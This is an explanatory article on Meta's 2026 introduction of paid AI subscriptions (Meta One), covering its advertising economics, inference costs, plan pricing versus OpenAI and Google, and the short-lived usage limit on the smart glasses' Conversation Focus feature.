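# Meta's charges for advanced AI features in 2026

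## How Meta made money before it charged for AI

On 1 July 2026, Social Media Today reported that Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, was adding charges for its advanced AI tools, and that these would extend to its smart glasses. Wearers would need a $19.99-a-month plan to use Conversation Focus, which amplifies the voice of the person they are facing, for more than three hours a month. Meta suspended that limit about three weeks later, according to Subscription Insider's *Meta Pauses Subscription Limits for Smart Glasses Feature After Pushback*. It kept the subscription, called Meta One, and launched it worldwide on 15 September.

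### Advertising and free apps

Meta gives its apps away and sells advertisers space in them. Its software ranks the available ads and shows each person the ones they seem most likely to act on. Advertising revenue is the number of ads shown multiplied by the average price per ad. In 2025, the number of ads rose 12% and the average price rose 9%, so advertising revenue grew 22%.

Meta (2026) reported in January that advertising brought in $196.2 billion of its $201.0 billion in revenue for 2025, or 97.6%. In December 2025, an average of 3.58 billion people a day used at least one of its apps. Dividing the year's advertising revenue by that number gives roughly $55 a year per daily user, or 15 cents a day.

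Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025 that ads let a company offer a service for free, and that they work best with a very large pool of advertisers. Even a good ranking system may find nothing to interest a given person among five advertisers, but it probably will among a million. He also said Meta had never thought seriously about offering phone support, because staffing the lines might cost $10 billion or $20 billion a year and revenue per person was too low to cover it. That cost comes to only about $3 to $6 a year per user.

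### What Meta sold before AI

Meta had charged ordinary users before, on a small scale. In February 2023 it introduced Meta Verified, at $11.99 a month on the web and $14.99 through the phone apps. Subscribers get a verified badge, protection against impersonators and better access to support staff. Meta reports the income only as part of "other revenue", which came to $2.6 billion in 2025 and also includes the fees businesses pay to message customers on WhatsApp. On Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026), the finance chief, Susan Li, said those WhatsApp fees had passed an annual rate of $2 billion. That would be around $500 million of the quarter's $801 million in other revenue. The remaining $300 million or so, about half a percent of Meta's total revenue for the quarter, would cover Meta Verified and everything else in the category.

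Meta introduced its ad-free subscription in Europe because European Union law restricted its use of personal data to target ads without consent. From November 2023, European users could either consent or pay €9.99 a month on the web, or €12.99 on a phone, for Facebook and Instagram without ads. A year later Meta cut the prices to €5.99 and €7.99. The European Commission decided in April 2025 that the arrangement broke the Digital Markets Act, the EU's rulebook for the largest online platforms, as Meta (2025) told investors that month. By January 2026 the company had agreed with the Commission on further changes to a free version with less personalised ads. The subscription is weak evidence of what people would pay for AI, since its subscribers were paying to remove ads.

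Meta also sells hardware, mainly Quest virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses, through a division called Reality Labs. The Quest 3S headset went on sale in late 2024 from $299.99. Reality Labs took in $2.2 billion in 2025, about 1.1% of Meta's revenue, and made an operating loss of $19.2 billion.

The glasses are the growing part of that business. Meta makes them with EssilorLuxottica, the eyewear group that owns Ray-Ban and Oakley. They look like ordinary glasses but contain cameras, microphones and small speakers that leave the ear open, and most models have no screen. A wearer can take photos and videos, make calls, listen to music and ask Meta AI, the company's general assistant, about whatever is in view. The glasses can also translate live conversation, in 20 languages as of June 2026.

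That month Meta introduced a line under its own name, Meta Glasses, starting at $299. A version designed with Kylie Jenner costs $399, according to The American Bazaar (2026). Notebookcheck reported an Amazon price of $379 for the second-generation Ray-Ban Meta. Two Ray-Ban frames intended mainly for prescription lenses went on sale in April 2026 from $499, according to MediaPost's *Meta Provides Details On Upcoming AI Smart Glasses*.

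Meta says it has sold "millions of units" of its smart glasses over five years, but gives no exact count. Zuckerberg told investors in January 2026 that sales had more than tripled in 2025. The research firm Counterpoint, cited by Techopedia, estimated that Meta had 82% of worldwide smart-glasses shipments in the second half of that year. Until July 2026, buyers paid once for the glasses, and all the built-in software was free to use, according to UploadVR's *Subscription Now Required For Longer Access To Some Meta Glasses Features*. Features that Meta added by update therefore brought in no more money from existing owners.

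### Why an AI assistant is harder to give away

Running a trained AI model to answer a request is called inference, and it uses computing power every time. Meta's feeds also depend on inference, because AI models select the posts and ads, but the company tries to keep those models cheap to run. Li said in January 2026 that Meta does not usually run its largest advertising models on live requests because their size would make that "too cost prohibitive". It uses them to train smaller models, which handle those requests.

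An assistant has to compose something new for each person. A chatbot writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and does a fresh round of computation for each one. In a reasoning mode, the model first writes out long intermediate working, so it may generate many times more text than the person reads. Long requests also reduce the number of people a chip can serve at once. Image generators typically start from random noise and refine it in repeated passes, between 20 and 50 in the models tested for *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026). A video generator has to do the same for many frames.

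Public figures on what this costs are mostly in energy rather than dollars. Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, collected 134 published estimates, adjusted them to count the same parts of a data centre, and took the median for each kind of task:

| Task | Energy (watt-hours) | Multiple of a short answer |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 1 |
| One image | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| Reasoning answer | 4.7 | 14 |
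| One short video clip | 124 | 365 |
| One task for a coding agent | 150 | 440 |

The ranking of tasks by energy use is more reliable than the multiples between them. Estimates for a reasoning answer run from 1.1 to 34 watt-hours, and nine of the ten behind Bahi's figure come from a single modelling study. The extra energy used for reasoning also varies by model. In tests described by Fortune (2025), OpenAI's largest gpt-oss model used only about 60% more energy on its highest reasoning setting than on its lowest. For video, *Where Do the Joules Go?* reports about 7 to 322 watt-hours per clip, depending heavily on resolution and the number of frames. But *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, by Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, estimates 0.31 watt-hours for an ordinary query, nearly the same as Bahi's figure, and also estimates that long reasoning takes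 more than ten times as much.

Meta's ad revenue could cover the electricity for free AI features, but the chips are a greater difficulty. At an assumed 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the power for one short video costs a little over a cent, while Meta earns 15 cents a day from a daily user. The chips are expensive, Meta did not have enough of them, and those generating videos cannot rank ads at the same time. Li said in January 2026 that demand for computing inside the company had grown faster than supply, and that the shortage would probably last through much of the year.

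A fairly small share of heavy use can raise total energy use. If nine requests out of ten are short answers and the tenth is a reasoning answer that takes 14 times the energy, the ten together use as much energy as 23 short answers. Oviedo and colleagues reach a similar result for a whole data centre, where long reasoning in 10% of requests can more than double energy consumption.

A company in this position has a reason to leave light use free and limit heavy use. It can set a usage allowance, the amount of a feature that a person may use before having to wait for a reset or move to a higher plan. Meta limited Conversation Focus this way. Carey (2026) reports in *Meta glasses users face subscription fee for on-device feature* that wearers got three hours free each calendar month, or 15 hours with the $19.99 plan.

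The cost argument fits that feature badly, though, because it runs on the chip in the glasses, not on Meta's servers. Wareable's *Software Version 26 limits the on-device Conversation Focus tool to three hours* notes that the feature needs no internet connection. Meta has to pay to develop and maintain it, but an extra hour of use costs the company almost nothing.

### How Meta came to have AI to sell

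Meta AI launched in 2023 as a free assistant inside the company's apps, running on Meta's own Llama models. It quickly reached a very large audience because the apps already had one. The assistant had almost a billion monthly users at the end of April 2025, when Meta also released a separate Meta AI app, and more than a billion by October. Fortune (2025) pointed out that the October figure counted people who used the assistant anywhere in Meta's apps. Meta told the magazine at the time that it would not place ads inside conversations with the chatbot, but it planned to use what people said there to choose the ads and posts they saw elsewhere. The assistant could therefore earn money only indirectly, by making other ads work better.

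Meta's AI models were a weaker point than its audience. The Decoder's *Meta One* mentions problems with the Llama series. In June 2025 Meta began rebuilding its AI research, investing $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a start-up that prepares training data for AI developers. Ammon News' *Meta expands subscription push with new AI-focused plans* (2026) reports that the deal brought Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to Meta to lead its AI work. According to its accounts, Meta spent $18.3 billion in 2025 on stakes in companies that are not publicly traded, up from $11 million the year before.

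The new research group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, took about ten months to release its first model, Muse Spark. By Meta's *First Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) on 29 April, the model was running a rebuilt Meta AI in the apps and on the web. Li reported that sessions per user had risen by a double-digit percentage since the change. Zuckerberg said that product teams, which had been building prototypes on Meta's older models or on models rented from other companies, could now build on a strong model of Meta's own.

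### What Meta's executives said about a paid tier

Zuckerberg had talked publicly about charging for AI since at least April 2025, when he compared it with television on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said ads can fund social media, but Netflix and ESPN have to charge because ads probably could not cover the cost of making their programmes. He expected Meta to keep a free assistant with ads, but for people "using arbitrary amounts of compute", he said, "I'm sure we'll end up having a premium service."

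He told investors much the same on Meta's earnings call on 30 April (Meta, 2025). Besides ads and product recommendations, he saw an opportunity in "a premium service for people who want to unlock more compute". Meta's habit was to build a product, get it to a very large number of people and only then look for revenue, and he expected to focus on growth "for at least the next year". Engadget's *Meta is a mulling ads and a 'premium' version of its AI* compared this with the company's handling of Threads, its text-based social network, which began testing ads that month, long after it had passed hundreds of millions of users.

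In January 2026, Meta first hinted at a wider range of subscriptions for its apps, according to MediaPost's *Meta Eyes New Subscription Ecosystem For Social, AI, Creators, Business*. On the 28 January call, Zuckerberg said there would be opportunities for Meta AI "both in terms of subscriptions and advertising", but apologised for how few details he could give. When an analyst asked whether Meta could earn money from things other than ads, he said it was working on them. He added that ads would remain "by far, the most important driver of growth" for the next couple of years, and that even a very fast-growing new business would take time to matter next to the ad business because of its size.

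By the April 2026 call, the two executives were discussing the personal agent Meta was developing, a program that would carry out tasks for its user. Li said one could imagine "commission structures or a premium offering". Zuckerberg thought that the more people wanted from an agent, the more they would pay for "premium or high compute versions of it". A year earlier, he had similarly described the paid service as a way to buy more computing power. Neither gave a price or a date on the call, but Meta announced its first prices for Meta AI the following month.

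## May and June 2026: the first prices for Meta AI

On 27 May 2026 Naomi Gleit, Meta's head of product, announced in an Instagram video that the company would start selling extra features in its social apps worldwide. She also said it would test paid plans for Meta AI under the name Meta One.

### The app plans and their trials

Instagram Plus and Facebook Plus cost $3.99 a month each and WhatsApp Plus costs $2.99, according to FOX 5 NY's *Meta unveils subscription plans for Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp*. These App Plus plans mostly offer customisation and extra features for Stories, the posts that normally disappear after 24 hours. Perez (2026) reports in *Meta launches Instagram, Facebook, and WhatsApp subscriptions* that Instagram subscribers can see how many people rewatched a Story, keep one up for longer than a day, and preview someone else's without appearing among its viewers. WhatsApp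 Plus adds themes, ringtones, premium stickers and more pinned chats. Features like these should cost Meta very little per use, so it can charge a flat fee without metering them.

Meta was only testing these plans in March, though some later articles, such as one from Ammon News in September, say they arrived that month. On 30 March Meta confirmed to the news agency AFP that it was testing a paid version of Instagram in a few countries. Arab News' *Meta says testing subscription tier for Instagram* (2026) names Japan, Mexico and the Philippines, citing TechCrunch, and gives a price of around $2 a month. A WhatsApp trial followed in April, according to The Keyword. Meta began worldwide sales only with the May announcement, charging about twice the trial price for Instagram.

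### Two plans for Meta AI

Meta set the price of Meta One Plus at $7.99 a month and Meta One Premium at $19.99. (It renamed the cheaper plan Meta One Core in September.) Meta planned to start testing the plans in June in Singapore, Guatemala and Bolivia. These countries have about 35 million people in total, so very few of Meta AI's roughly one billion users could buy either plan at first.

*Meta to sell AI chatbot subscriptions to offset spending* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried in The Star, states that people could keep using Meta AI for free, including to make images and videos, but would reach a limit if they did so repeatedly. Subscribers would have a higher limit. Gleit also promised that subscribers could get more from Meta's AI glasses, though the company did not say how much more until July.

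Both AI plans also include the three App Plus plans, which would cost $10.97 a month if bought separately at the announced prices. That is $2.98 more than Meta One Plus, so someone who wanted all three would save money by buying Meta One Plus, even if they never used the AI. Sales of Meta One Plus are therefore a poor measure of how much people will pay for AI. Sales of Premium are a better measure, because upgrading to it costs another $12 a month and adds only more AI use.

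Meta announced two plans for creators and businesses at the same time. Meta One Essential, at $14.99, includes a verified badge and protection against impersonators. Meta One Advanced, at $49.99, adds more prominent placement in search results and human support. The Decoder lists Saudi Arabia, Morocco, Thailand and Bangladesh as the test countries. Helen Ma, Meta's head of subscriptions, told Bloomberg that the company hoped to later sell access to AI agents alongside these plans.

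Meta One Plus includes Instagram Plus and the other app plans, but the names caused confusion from the start. In *Meta's Premium Branding Mess*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler counted seven plans, four with "Plus" in the name, and concluded that Meta One Plus seemed to have nothing to do with the app plans.

### How the allowance works

Meta sets out its rules on a help page, *Manage AI usage for your Meta One plan*. In the version from about early July 2026, the paid plans raise the limits on two kinds of use:

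- making and editing images and videos with Meta's advanced models
- Thinking mode, Meta AI's reasoning mode for complex tasks and questions, which is available only in the Meta AI app and on the meta.ai website

The list does not include ordinary chat, which takes far less computing. By November, Meta's page about Premium listed only image and video generation as examples and did not mention Thinking mode.

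Free users have a daily limit, and when they reach it they can either wait for it to refresh or subscribe. Subscribers have an allowance for the whole billing cycle, which is a month on these plans. It refreshes on the next payment date, and anything left over expires. Subscribers cannot sell their unused allowance, give it away or move it to another account. If they cancel, they can use what remains until the end of the cycle they have paid for.

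All profiles that a person links in Accounts Center, Meta's shared settings page for its apps, draw on the same allowance. Making a video on Instagram therefore leaves less of it for the Meta AI app, and a person with two linked Instagram profiles does not get twice as much.

Meta did not publish the size of any of these allowances. It declined to give Bloomberg the limits and said only that Premium came with meaningfully more usage than the cheaper plan. It also does not explain on the help page how much of the allowance a video uses compared with an image, or whether subscribers who run out can fall back on the free daily limit.

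Nusca (2026), in *With subscription plans, Meta finally moves to diversify its revenue*, wrote that Meta AI would cost $8 to $20 a month "depending on usage". Each plan has a fixed price, so the bill does not rise with use. A subscriber who reaches the limit has to stop using the metered features or move to a larger plan.

### One subscriber's month

Meta has not released its limits, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose that free users can make 10 images a day, that Meta One Plus subscribers can make 400 a month, and that a woman in Singapore uses Meta AI to design greeting cards.

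On 10 June she makes her tenth image by mid-afternoon and reaches the free limit. She could wait until the next day, but she has an order to finish, so she pays $7.99. Her billing cycle runs until 9 July. Over the next two weeks she makes 250 images in the Meta AI app and 100 on Instagram. She has linked the two accounts, so both totals count against the same 400-image limit and she has 50 images left.

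She uses those up on 28 June. Her allowance refreshes on 10 July, so she has to wait 12 days or upgrade to Premium. If she had made only 300 images by 9 July, the other 100 would have expired, and she would have started the new cycle with 400, not 500. If she had cancelled on 27 June with 50 images left, she could still have made them up to 9 July.

With these numbers, a free user who made 10 images every day would get 300 a month, not far short of the subscriber's 400. The subscriber's main advantage is that she can make a hundred in one afternoon, but she has to wait much longer for more if she runs out early. Meta's real figures could make the gap between free and paid use far larger or smaller, but the free limit would still be daily and the paid limit monthly.

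### Why sell the same features in two sizes

A Meta spokesperson told Bloomberg that Premium has the same features as Meta One Plus, in greater quantities. Meta's help page offers more use of Thinking mode with both plans, but BGR's *Here's What You Actually Get For Your Money* muddles the difference by describing Premium as adding more complex models, "like a Deep Thinking mode". *Meta Adds Paid Subscription Tiers Across Facebook, Instagram, and WhatsApp* (Jungco, 2026) makes a better comparison with cloud computing, where a customer gets a basic amount free and pays for heavier workloads.

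The most obvious reason to sell AI with a usage allowance is that it limits how much any one subscriber can cost the company. Unlimited plans attract heavy users, such as people who make a lot of videos, because they have the most to gain. Meta has not disclosed its costs, so the ones in this example are made up. Suppose ten people each pay $7.99 a month for unlimited use. If eight of them cost $2 a month to serve and two cost $20, the company takes in $79.90 and spends $56. If five of the ten are heavy users, it spends $110 and loses money.

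Selling by quantity also helps a company charge more to the people who value the product most, without having to identify them. Someone who makes a few images a week has no reason to buy Premium, but someone who keeps using up the cheaper plan's allowance does. Both can try everything on the cheaper plan first. If Meta had reserved video generation for Premium subscribers, it would have had to persuade people to pay $19.99 for something they had never used.

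A third reason, which applies particularly during a test, is probably that a company can change unannounced limits as it learns how people use the product and what that costs, without changing the advertised price. This is less convenient for customers. Premium costs 2.5 times as much as Meta One Plus, so someone who only wants the AI gets a better rate from Premium if its allowance is more than 2.5 times as large, which nobody could check before buying. Siegler also found the jump from $7.99 to $19.99 odd, and guessed that Meta had avoided $14.99 because it already charged that for Meta One Essential.

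### How the prices compared with ChatGPT and Google

Meta's two prices were almost the same as those its largest rivals were already charging. OpenAI had sold an $8 ChatGPT plan in the United States since January, according to its announcement, *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (2026). Google had introduced its AI Plus plan there at $7.99. The Decoder's *Google overhauls its AI subscriptions at I/O 2026 with three tiers* (2026) lists the same price in May, and $19.99 for the next plan up, AI Pro.

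| Company | Around $8 a month | Around $20 a month | Higher plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta (May 2026) | Meta One Plus, $7.99 | Meta One Premium, $19.99 | None for personal use |
| OpenAI (January 2026) | ChatGPT Go, $8 | ChatGPT Plus, $20 | ChatGPT Pro, $200 |
| Google (May 2026) | AI Plus, $7.99 | AI Pro, $19.99 | AI Ultra, $100 or $200 |

The Next Web's *Meta is charging for its AI chatbot for the first time* was wrong to say that neither OpenAI nor Google had a plan near $7.99. It compared Meta's cheaper plan with OpenAI's and Google's $20 plans.

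On 8 June, a Google product lead announced that AI Plus would drop to $4.99 and come with 400 gigabytes of storage, double the previous amount, according to Engadget's *Google cuts the price of its AI Plus plan* (2026). 9to5Google (2026) reported that existing subscribers would get the lower price when their plan next renewed. Meta's cheapest AI plan therefore cost $3 more than Google's in the month Meta's tests were due to begin. The top of the price range has since risen, and by November OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers* listed versions of Pro at $100, $200 and $500.

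The Decoder wrote in May that Meta was following OpenAI and Google in charging customers for more computing. The comparison is only partly true, because both rivals also put different features in different plans. ChatGPT Go was built around a fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, while Plus subscribers got more access to the reasoning model GPT-5.2 Thinking and could use OpenAI's coding agent. Google's AI Pro came with 5 terabytes of storage and a basic version of YouTube Premium.

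OpenAI and Google also told customers how much more use they would get by paying, which Meta did not. OpenAI advertised Go as having ten times the messages, file uploads and image creation of the free version. Google's AI Plus doubled the free limits in its Gemini app, and AI Pro quadrupled them. A buyer could therefore see that Pro gave twice as much use as Plus for 2.5 times the price, with the storage and other extras to make up the difference.

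Google (2026) announced in May that it was replacing daily prompt limits with limits based on the computing each request takes. The new allowance refreshes every five hours until the user reaches a weekly cap. People who reach the limit on Google's biggest models can continue with smaller ones, and AI Pro and Ultra subscribers can buy extra credits for some tools. Running out is therefore less disruptive than under Meta's system, where the wait can last most of a month.

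### The plans do not remove advertisements

Meta One does not remove ads, although some sites reported that it would. Miller (2026), in *Meta Introduces Meta One Subscription Service for Ad-Free Experience*, wrote that subscribers could use Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp without ads from $7.99 a month. Meta's overview of the service lists the benefits of every Meta One plan, from app icons to cloud storage, and an ad-free experience is not among them. Meta's separate descriptions of the $7.99 plan and Premium don't mention one either. PhoneArena's *Facebook, Instagram, and WhatsApp are no longer just free apps anymore* got this right the day after the announcement, and its writer gave the lack of any sign of ad removal as a reason not to subscribe.

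The mistake probably came from Meta's separate ad-free subscription in Europe. Meta introduced a similar one in Britain in 2025. Arab News' *Meta launches paid subscriptions for Instagram, Facebook, WhatsApp* (2026) describes the new plans and mentions the European subscription at the end, so a hurried reader could easily have thought they were the same product. ChatGPT's pricing may have added to the confusion, since OpenAI had said in January that it would test ads in the free version and in Go but keep them out of the $20 Plus plan.

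## July 2026: the charge reaches the smart glasses

When Naomi Gleit announced Meta One in May, she promised that subscribers would get more from Meta's AI glasses but gave no details. Meta published the details over about five days at the end of June, in a social media post, release notes and a help page.

### How the news came out

David Woodland, a Meta employee, posted a list of the company's latest AI features on X on 26 June, according to the timestamp in the post's ID number. At the bottom, Woodland wrote that the Premium plan would give owners "expanded access to conversation focus and premium device support". Meta's *AI glasses release notes* (2026) for the week of 29 June contain almost the same sentence. Neither the post nor the notes mention a monthly limit.

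The limit appeared on a help page. The Verge first reported it in *Meta is adding ridiculous 'rate limits' and a soft paywall*, writing that Conversation Focus would "soon" be free for only three hours a month. Sood (2026), in *Meta now wants you to pay for this smart glasses feature*, had cited The Verge's article by late morning UTC on 1 July. Social Media Today published Hutchinson's (2026) *Meta will charge for access to advanced AI features* the same day. Hutchinson wrote that Meta had "officially announced" the change on the help page the day before, which would be 30 June.

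Meta had confirmed a narrower charge for the glasses than the general charge for AI features that Hutchinson's title suggests. Thurrott's *Meta Introduces Monthly Usage Limit for an Accessibility Feature* quotes Meta's help page: "No subscription is required to use AI glasses." All owners would get free monthly use of "certain features", and anyone who reached a limit could upgrade to Premium or wait. 9to5Google's *Meta slaps a premium subscription on an existing smart glasses feature* reproduces another passage, which offers Premium subscribers expanded access to "features like conversation focus". That wording left room for more limits later, but Meta told The Verge that the limit "currently" applied only to Conversation Focus, according to 9to5Mac's *Accessibility paywall on Meta Glasses 'paused' after condemnation*.

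Premium device support is a customer-service benefit. Chokkattu (2026) explains in *Meta Is Charging a Subscription for Smart Glasses Features*, a WIRED article of 2 July, that subscribers with a problem would get faster access to what Meta calls "human experts", trained on the features of the glasses. The article does not give waiting times for subscribers or non-subscribers. A monthly fee suits this benefit fairly well, because Meta has to pay staff for the time they spend helping people. Zuckerberg had said that he never seriously considered phone support because of the cost of staffing phone lines. By late November, Meta listed neither device support nor Conversation Focus among the benefits of Premium.

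### How Conversation Focus works

The glasses have to separate a voice from the noise before they can amplify it through their speakers. Jaloza's *AI Glasses v21 Software Update*, a post on Meta's blog, names beamforming as the main technique. Beamforming combines the signals from several microphones to favour sound from one direction. Ray-Ban Meta glasses have five microphones. Meta also uses beamforming in live translation to tell the wearer's voice from the other speaker's, according to the company's *Speaking Our Languages*.

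Beamforming uses the slight differences in when a sound reaches each microphone. Suppose two microphones are 14 centimetres apart, one on each side of the frame. The voice of someone straight ahead reaches both at once, so adding the two signals doubles its strength. Sound travels at about 343 metres a second, so a noise from directly to the left reaches the right-hand microphone about 0.41 milliseconds after it reaches the left-hand one. If the noise is a 1,000-hertz tone, which repeats every millisecond, the two signals are about two-fifths of a cycle out of step and mostly cancel. Their sum is only 28% as strong as for the same tone from the front.

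Adding the signals from two microphones would not be enough in a restaurant, though, because speech and background noise both cover a wide range of frequencies. At 2,000 hertz, the same delay is about four-fifths of a cycle, so the signals are nearly back in step and 84% of the noise gets through. The pair also cannot separate sounds in front from sounds behind, because a voice directly behind the wearer also reaches both microphones at once. Engineers deal with these problems by placing more microphones around the frame and adjusting each frequency separately. Meta's processing is probably much more elaborate than this example.

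The wearer aims the feature by facing the person speaking. Meta's *How to use conversation focus on AI glasses* recommends staying within six feet of that person and says the feature suits restaurants and work events but not extremely loud places. It does not work for faint speech or whispers. The amplified voice sounds slightly "brighter" than the original, to help the wearer separate it from the noise.

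Sood describes Conversation Focus as turning down background noise, but the speakers leave the ear open, so the wearer still hears the room directly. The feature makes one voice louder relative to everything else. Meta states in its instructions that the feature is not a hearing aid or medical device and is meant for people with normal hearing.

First-time users have to listen to an audio tour. After that they can start the feature in three ways:

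- by saying "Hey Meta, start conversation focus"
- from the Meta AI app on their phone
- by holding a finger on the touchpad at the side of the glasses, if they have assigned that gesture to it

Swiping forward on the touchpad makes the voice louder, and swiping back makes it quieter. A tap pauses or resumes Conversation Focus. The app also offers a Standard style, for natural-sounding voices, and a Boosted style, which makes speech sharper in louder places. The feature pauses by itself when something else uses the microphones, such as a phone call or a video recording, and turns off when the wearer takes off the glasses and folds them.

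### From a free update to a paid extra

The idea goes back to at least 2020, when researchers at Facebook (now Meta) were working on enhanced hearing as part of a project on "perceptual superpowers", according to UploadVR's *Meta Smart Glasses 'Conversation Focus' Will Boost Nearby Voices*. Their early work used specialised in-ear devices.

Meta announced Conversation Focus at its Connect conference in September 2025 as a software update that would also come to "our existing Ray-Ban Meta and Oakley Meta HSTN glasses" (Meta, 2025). People who already owned those models, or bought them that autumn, therefore had reason to consider it part of the product. As virtual.reality.news points out, Meta did not describe it as a subscription feature at the time.

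In December 2025 Meta said it was starting to release the feature in the United States and Canada through Early Access, a programme in which owners sign up to try new software. The feature seems to have taken a few weeks to reach people. UploadVR dates the start of the rollout to January, and Meta first listed the feature in its release notes on 3 February. The feature was free and had no time limit, according to HotHardware's *Meta Smart Glasses Face Backlash Over New Rate Limits And $20 Paywall*.

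The paid plan arrived together with a much wider release. Meta said in its notes for the week of 29 June that it was gradually bringing Conversation Focus to 21 countries, including Britain, Germany, India and Japan. Most people in those countries would have had a limit on the feature from the first day, but the early-access users in North America stood to lose the unlimited use they had had for about half a year.

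### Three hours free, fifteen with Premium

Under the limit, glasses owners could use Conversation Focus for 3 hours a month for free, or 15 hours with Premium. Unused time did not carry over on either plan. The free allowance would refresh at the start of each calendar month, so someone who used it up by 5 July would have had to wait until August. The paid allowance would refresh at the start of each billing cycle. By contrast, Meta AI's free limit on images and video refreshes daily.

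Digital Trends calculates that the free allowance comes to about six minutes a day and the paid one to about thirty. People probably would not spread their use so evenly, since a noisy dinner might last an hour and a half. Two such dinners would use up the free allowance, and one every week would take about 6.5 hours a month.

Premium cost $19.99 and added 12 hours, so the lowest possible price for the extra time was about $1.67 an hour. Only a subscriber who used every minute would get that rate:

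| Use in a month | Hours beyond the free limit | Cost per extra hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 2 | $10.00 |
| 6.5 hours (a 90-minute dinner each week) | 3.5 | $5.71 |
| 10 hours | 7 | $2.86 |
| 15 hours | 12 | $1.67 |

No one could buy more than 15 hours a month, so even a subscriber who used the feature for an hour a day would have run out halfway through.

These prices are calculated as if the whole fee were for the glasses. Premium also included the three App Plus plans and more use of Meta AI, so a subscriber who wanted those anyway would have got the longer Conversation Focus allowance at no added cost. But an owner who wanted only that allowance had to buy Premium, because the $7.99 plan did not include it.

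A year of Premium cost $239.88, which would have been 80% of the price of the cheapest new Meta Glasses ($299 when they went on sale in June). The gap narrowed in the autumn, when Meta (2026) advertised one model, the Adventurer, from $249.

According to Meta's instructions in late July, Conversation Focus did not work on the $299 Meta Glasses or on the Ray-Ban frames intended mainly for prescription lenses. It is therefore fairer to compare the subscription with the second-generation Ray-Ban Meta, which Amazon was selling for $379. A year's subscription would have cost 63% of that.

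Chokkattu adds that owners had no way to check how much of their three-hour monthly allowance they had used, and would only have received a notification as they approached the limit. An owner who didn't know how much time was left would find it hard to decide whether to turn the feature on for a noisy lunch.

### The Verge's offline test

According to virtual.reality.news, Conversation Focus kept working when The Verge's staff tested it with the phone in Airplane Mode and with Wi-Fi and mobile data turned off.

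This is good evidence that Conversation Focus does not need Meta's servers while running. If the glasses had relied on a data centre to process the sound, the amplified voice would have stopped. The result also fits what Meta told WIRED, so the point seems undisputed.

Processing the audio on the glasses makes technical sense because the wearer hears the other person directly as well as through the speakers. If the amplified copy arrives noticeably late, it sounds like an echo, and a round trip over a mobile network would often take too long.

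The test therefore rules out data-centre costs as a reason for the limit, though it does not show what Meta spends developing the feature.

### Meta's first explanation

Meta told The Verge that most people use Conversation Focus for far less than three hours a month, according to Sood, and that the subscription was for "power users" who wanted more. The company gave WIRED a similar answer and said it was relying on data from Early Access. It also said it would listen to feedback and adjust the allowances.

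The claim about typical use is plausible, since many people may try a feature like this a few times and then forget about it. But the data came from people in two countries who had volunteered to test new software, and Meta did not publish the figures. Average use is also a poor guide to how the limit would affect people who rely on the feature, such as someone who works in a noisy café.

Meta's help page called the restriction a "rate limit", but a spokesperson told WIRED that it was "not an AI rate limit". Online services normally use rate limits to stop a few customers from overloading shared servers. The spokesperson's description is more accurate, because Conversation Focus does not use a shared server. Meta therefore needed another reason for the charge, and the spokesperson said that the subscription "supports that ongoing work".

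If Meta was right about how little people used the feature, subscriptions prompted by the limit could not have funded much work. As an invented example, suppose five million people had Conversation Focus, 2% of them wanted more than three hours a month, and half of those subscribed. Their 50,000 subscriptions would bring in about $12 million a year before app-store fees, compared with the $19.2 billion that Meta's Reality Labs division lost in 2025.

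UploadVR suggested that Meta might be trying to recover its research costs and make the glasses business more sustainable in the long term, or might be testing how the public would react to paid features. The second explanation fits the small sums better, although Meta could also be starting with a small charge before introducing larger ones.

### Was the limit ever in force?

Reporters disagreed about whether the limit had already begun. Engadget's *Meta puts rate limits on its smart glasses' Conversation Focus feature* reported that Meta had "quietly" applied it by 1 July, and Sood wrote that the feature was "now limited". Digital Trends also treated the limit as in place. The Verge, which found the help page first, wrote only that the limit was coming soon.

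Meta's statements support The Verge's account. A spokesperson told WIRED, for an article published on 2 July, that the company was "going to start testing" subscription plans with more features for its apps and glasses. When Meta backed down later that month, it said that Conversation Focus would "remain" free in Early Access, according to *Meta walks back limits for its smart glasses' Conversation Focus feature* (Chen, 25 July 2026). Android Authority's *Meta hits pause on controversial smart glasses subscription plans* (2026) says Meta paused "plans to implement" the limit, and Subscription Insider refers to "proposed" limits.

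The list of countries is another reason to doubt that many people ran into it. Meta had planned to begin testing the Premium plan in Singapore, Guatemala and Bolivia, none of which was among the 21 countries due to get Conversation Focus. Unless Meta had already extended the test elsewhere, an owner who reached three hours would have had no plan to buy. The wider release of Conversation Focus may not have gone far, since by late July Meta's instructions again described it as available only through Early Access in the United States and Canada.

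Meta called the arrangement a "subscription test" when pausing it, so it may have tried the limit on a small group. But none of these reports describes an owner whose glasses stopped amplifying after three hours. Meta most likely announced the limit and withdrew it before it affected more than a few people, if any.

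## July and August 2026: the objections and the suspended limit

Meta announced the glasses limit at the end of June and suspended it in late July. In between, technology writers and owners raised five main objections, and Meta answered some better than others.

### A charge with no server costs behind it

Ben Lovejoy of 9to5Mac argued that because Conversation Focus doesn't use Meta's servers, there was "no possible justification for charging for it". Karl Bode likewise wrote in Techdirt's *Meta Backs Off Sloppy Gambit To Nickel-And-Dime AI Glasses Customers* (2026) that Meta had asked people to pay more "for no technical reason".

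Bode is right about the technology, but Lovejoy's conclusion goes too far. Showing a film to one more person costs the studio almost nothing, but that person still has to pay because ticket sales must cover the cost of making the film. Meta had been researching enhanced hearing for years and needed to recover the cost of that research. UploadVR points out that people already pay subscriptions for features of other devices, such as online multiplayer on games consoles and the detection of people and pets by home cameras. It also concedes that most of those features use the company's servers, which makes charging for them easier to justify.

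In late July, Meta spokesperson Tyler Yee gave The Verge a broader defence, which Android Authority quotes. He said Meta sells the glasses at "accessible prices" to reach as many people as possible, and that "charging power users for expanded use of premium features" helps pay for this. On this account, the subscription recovers some of the cost of the hardware and future research, not the cost of running the feature. That is a coherent reason to charge heavy users for something, and Reality Labs' losses make it believable that Meta wants the money.

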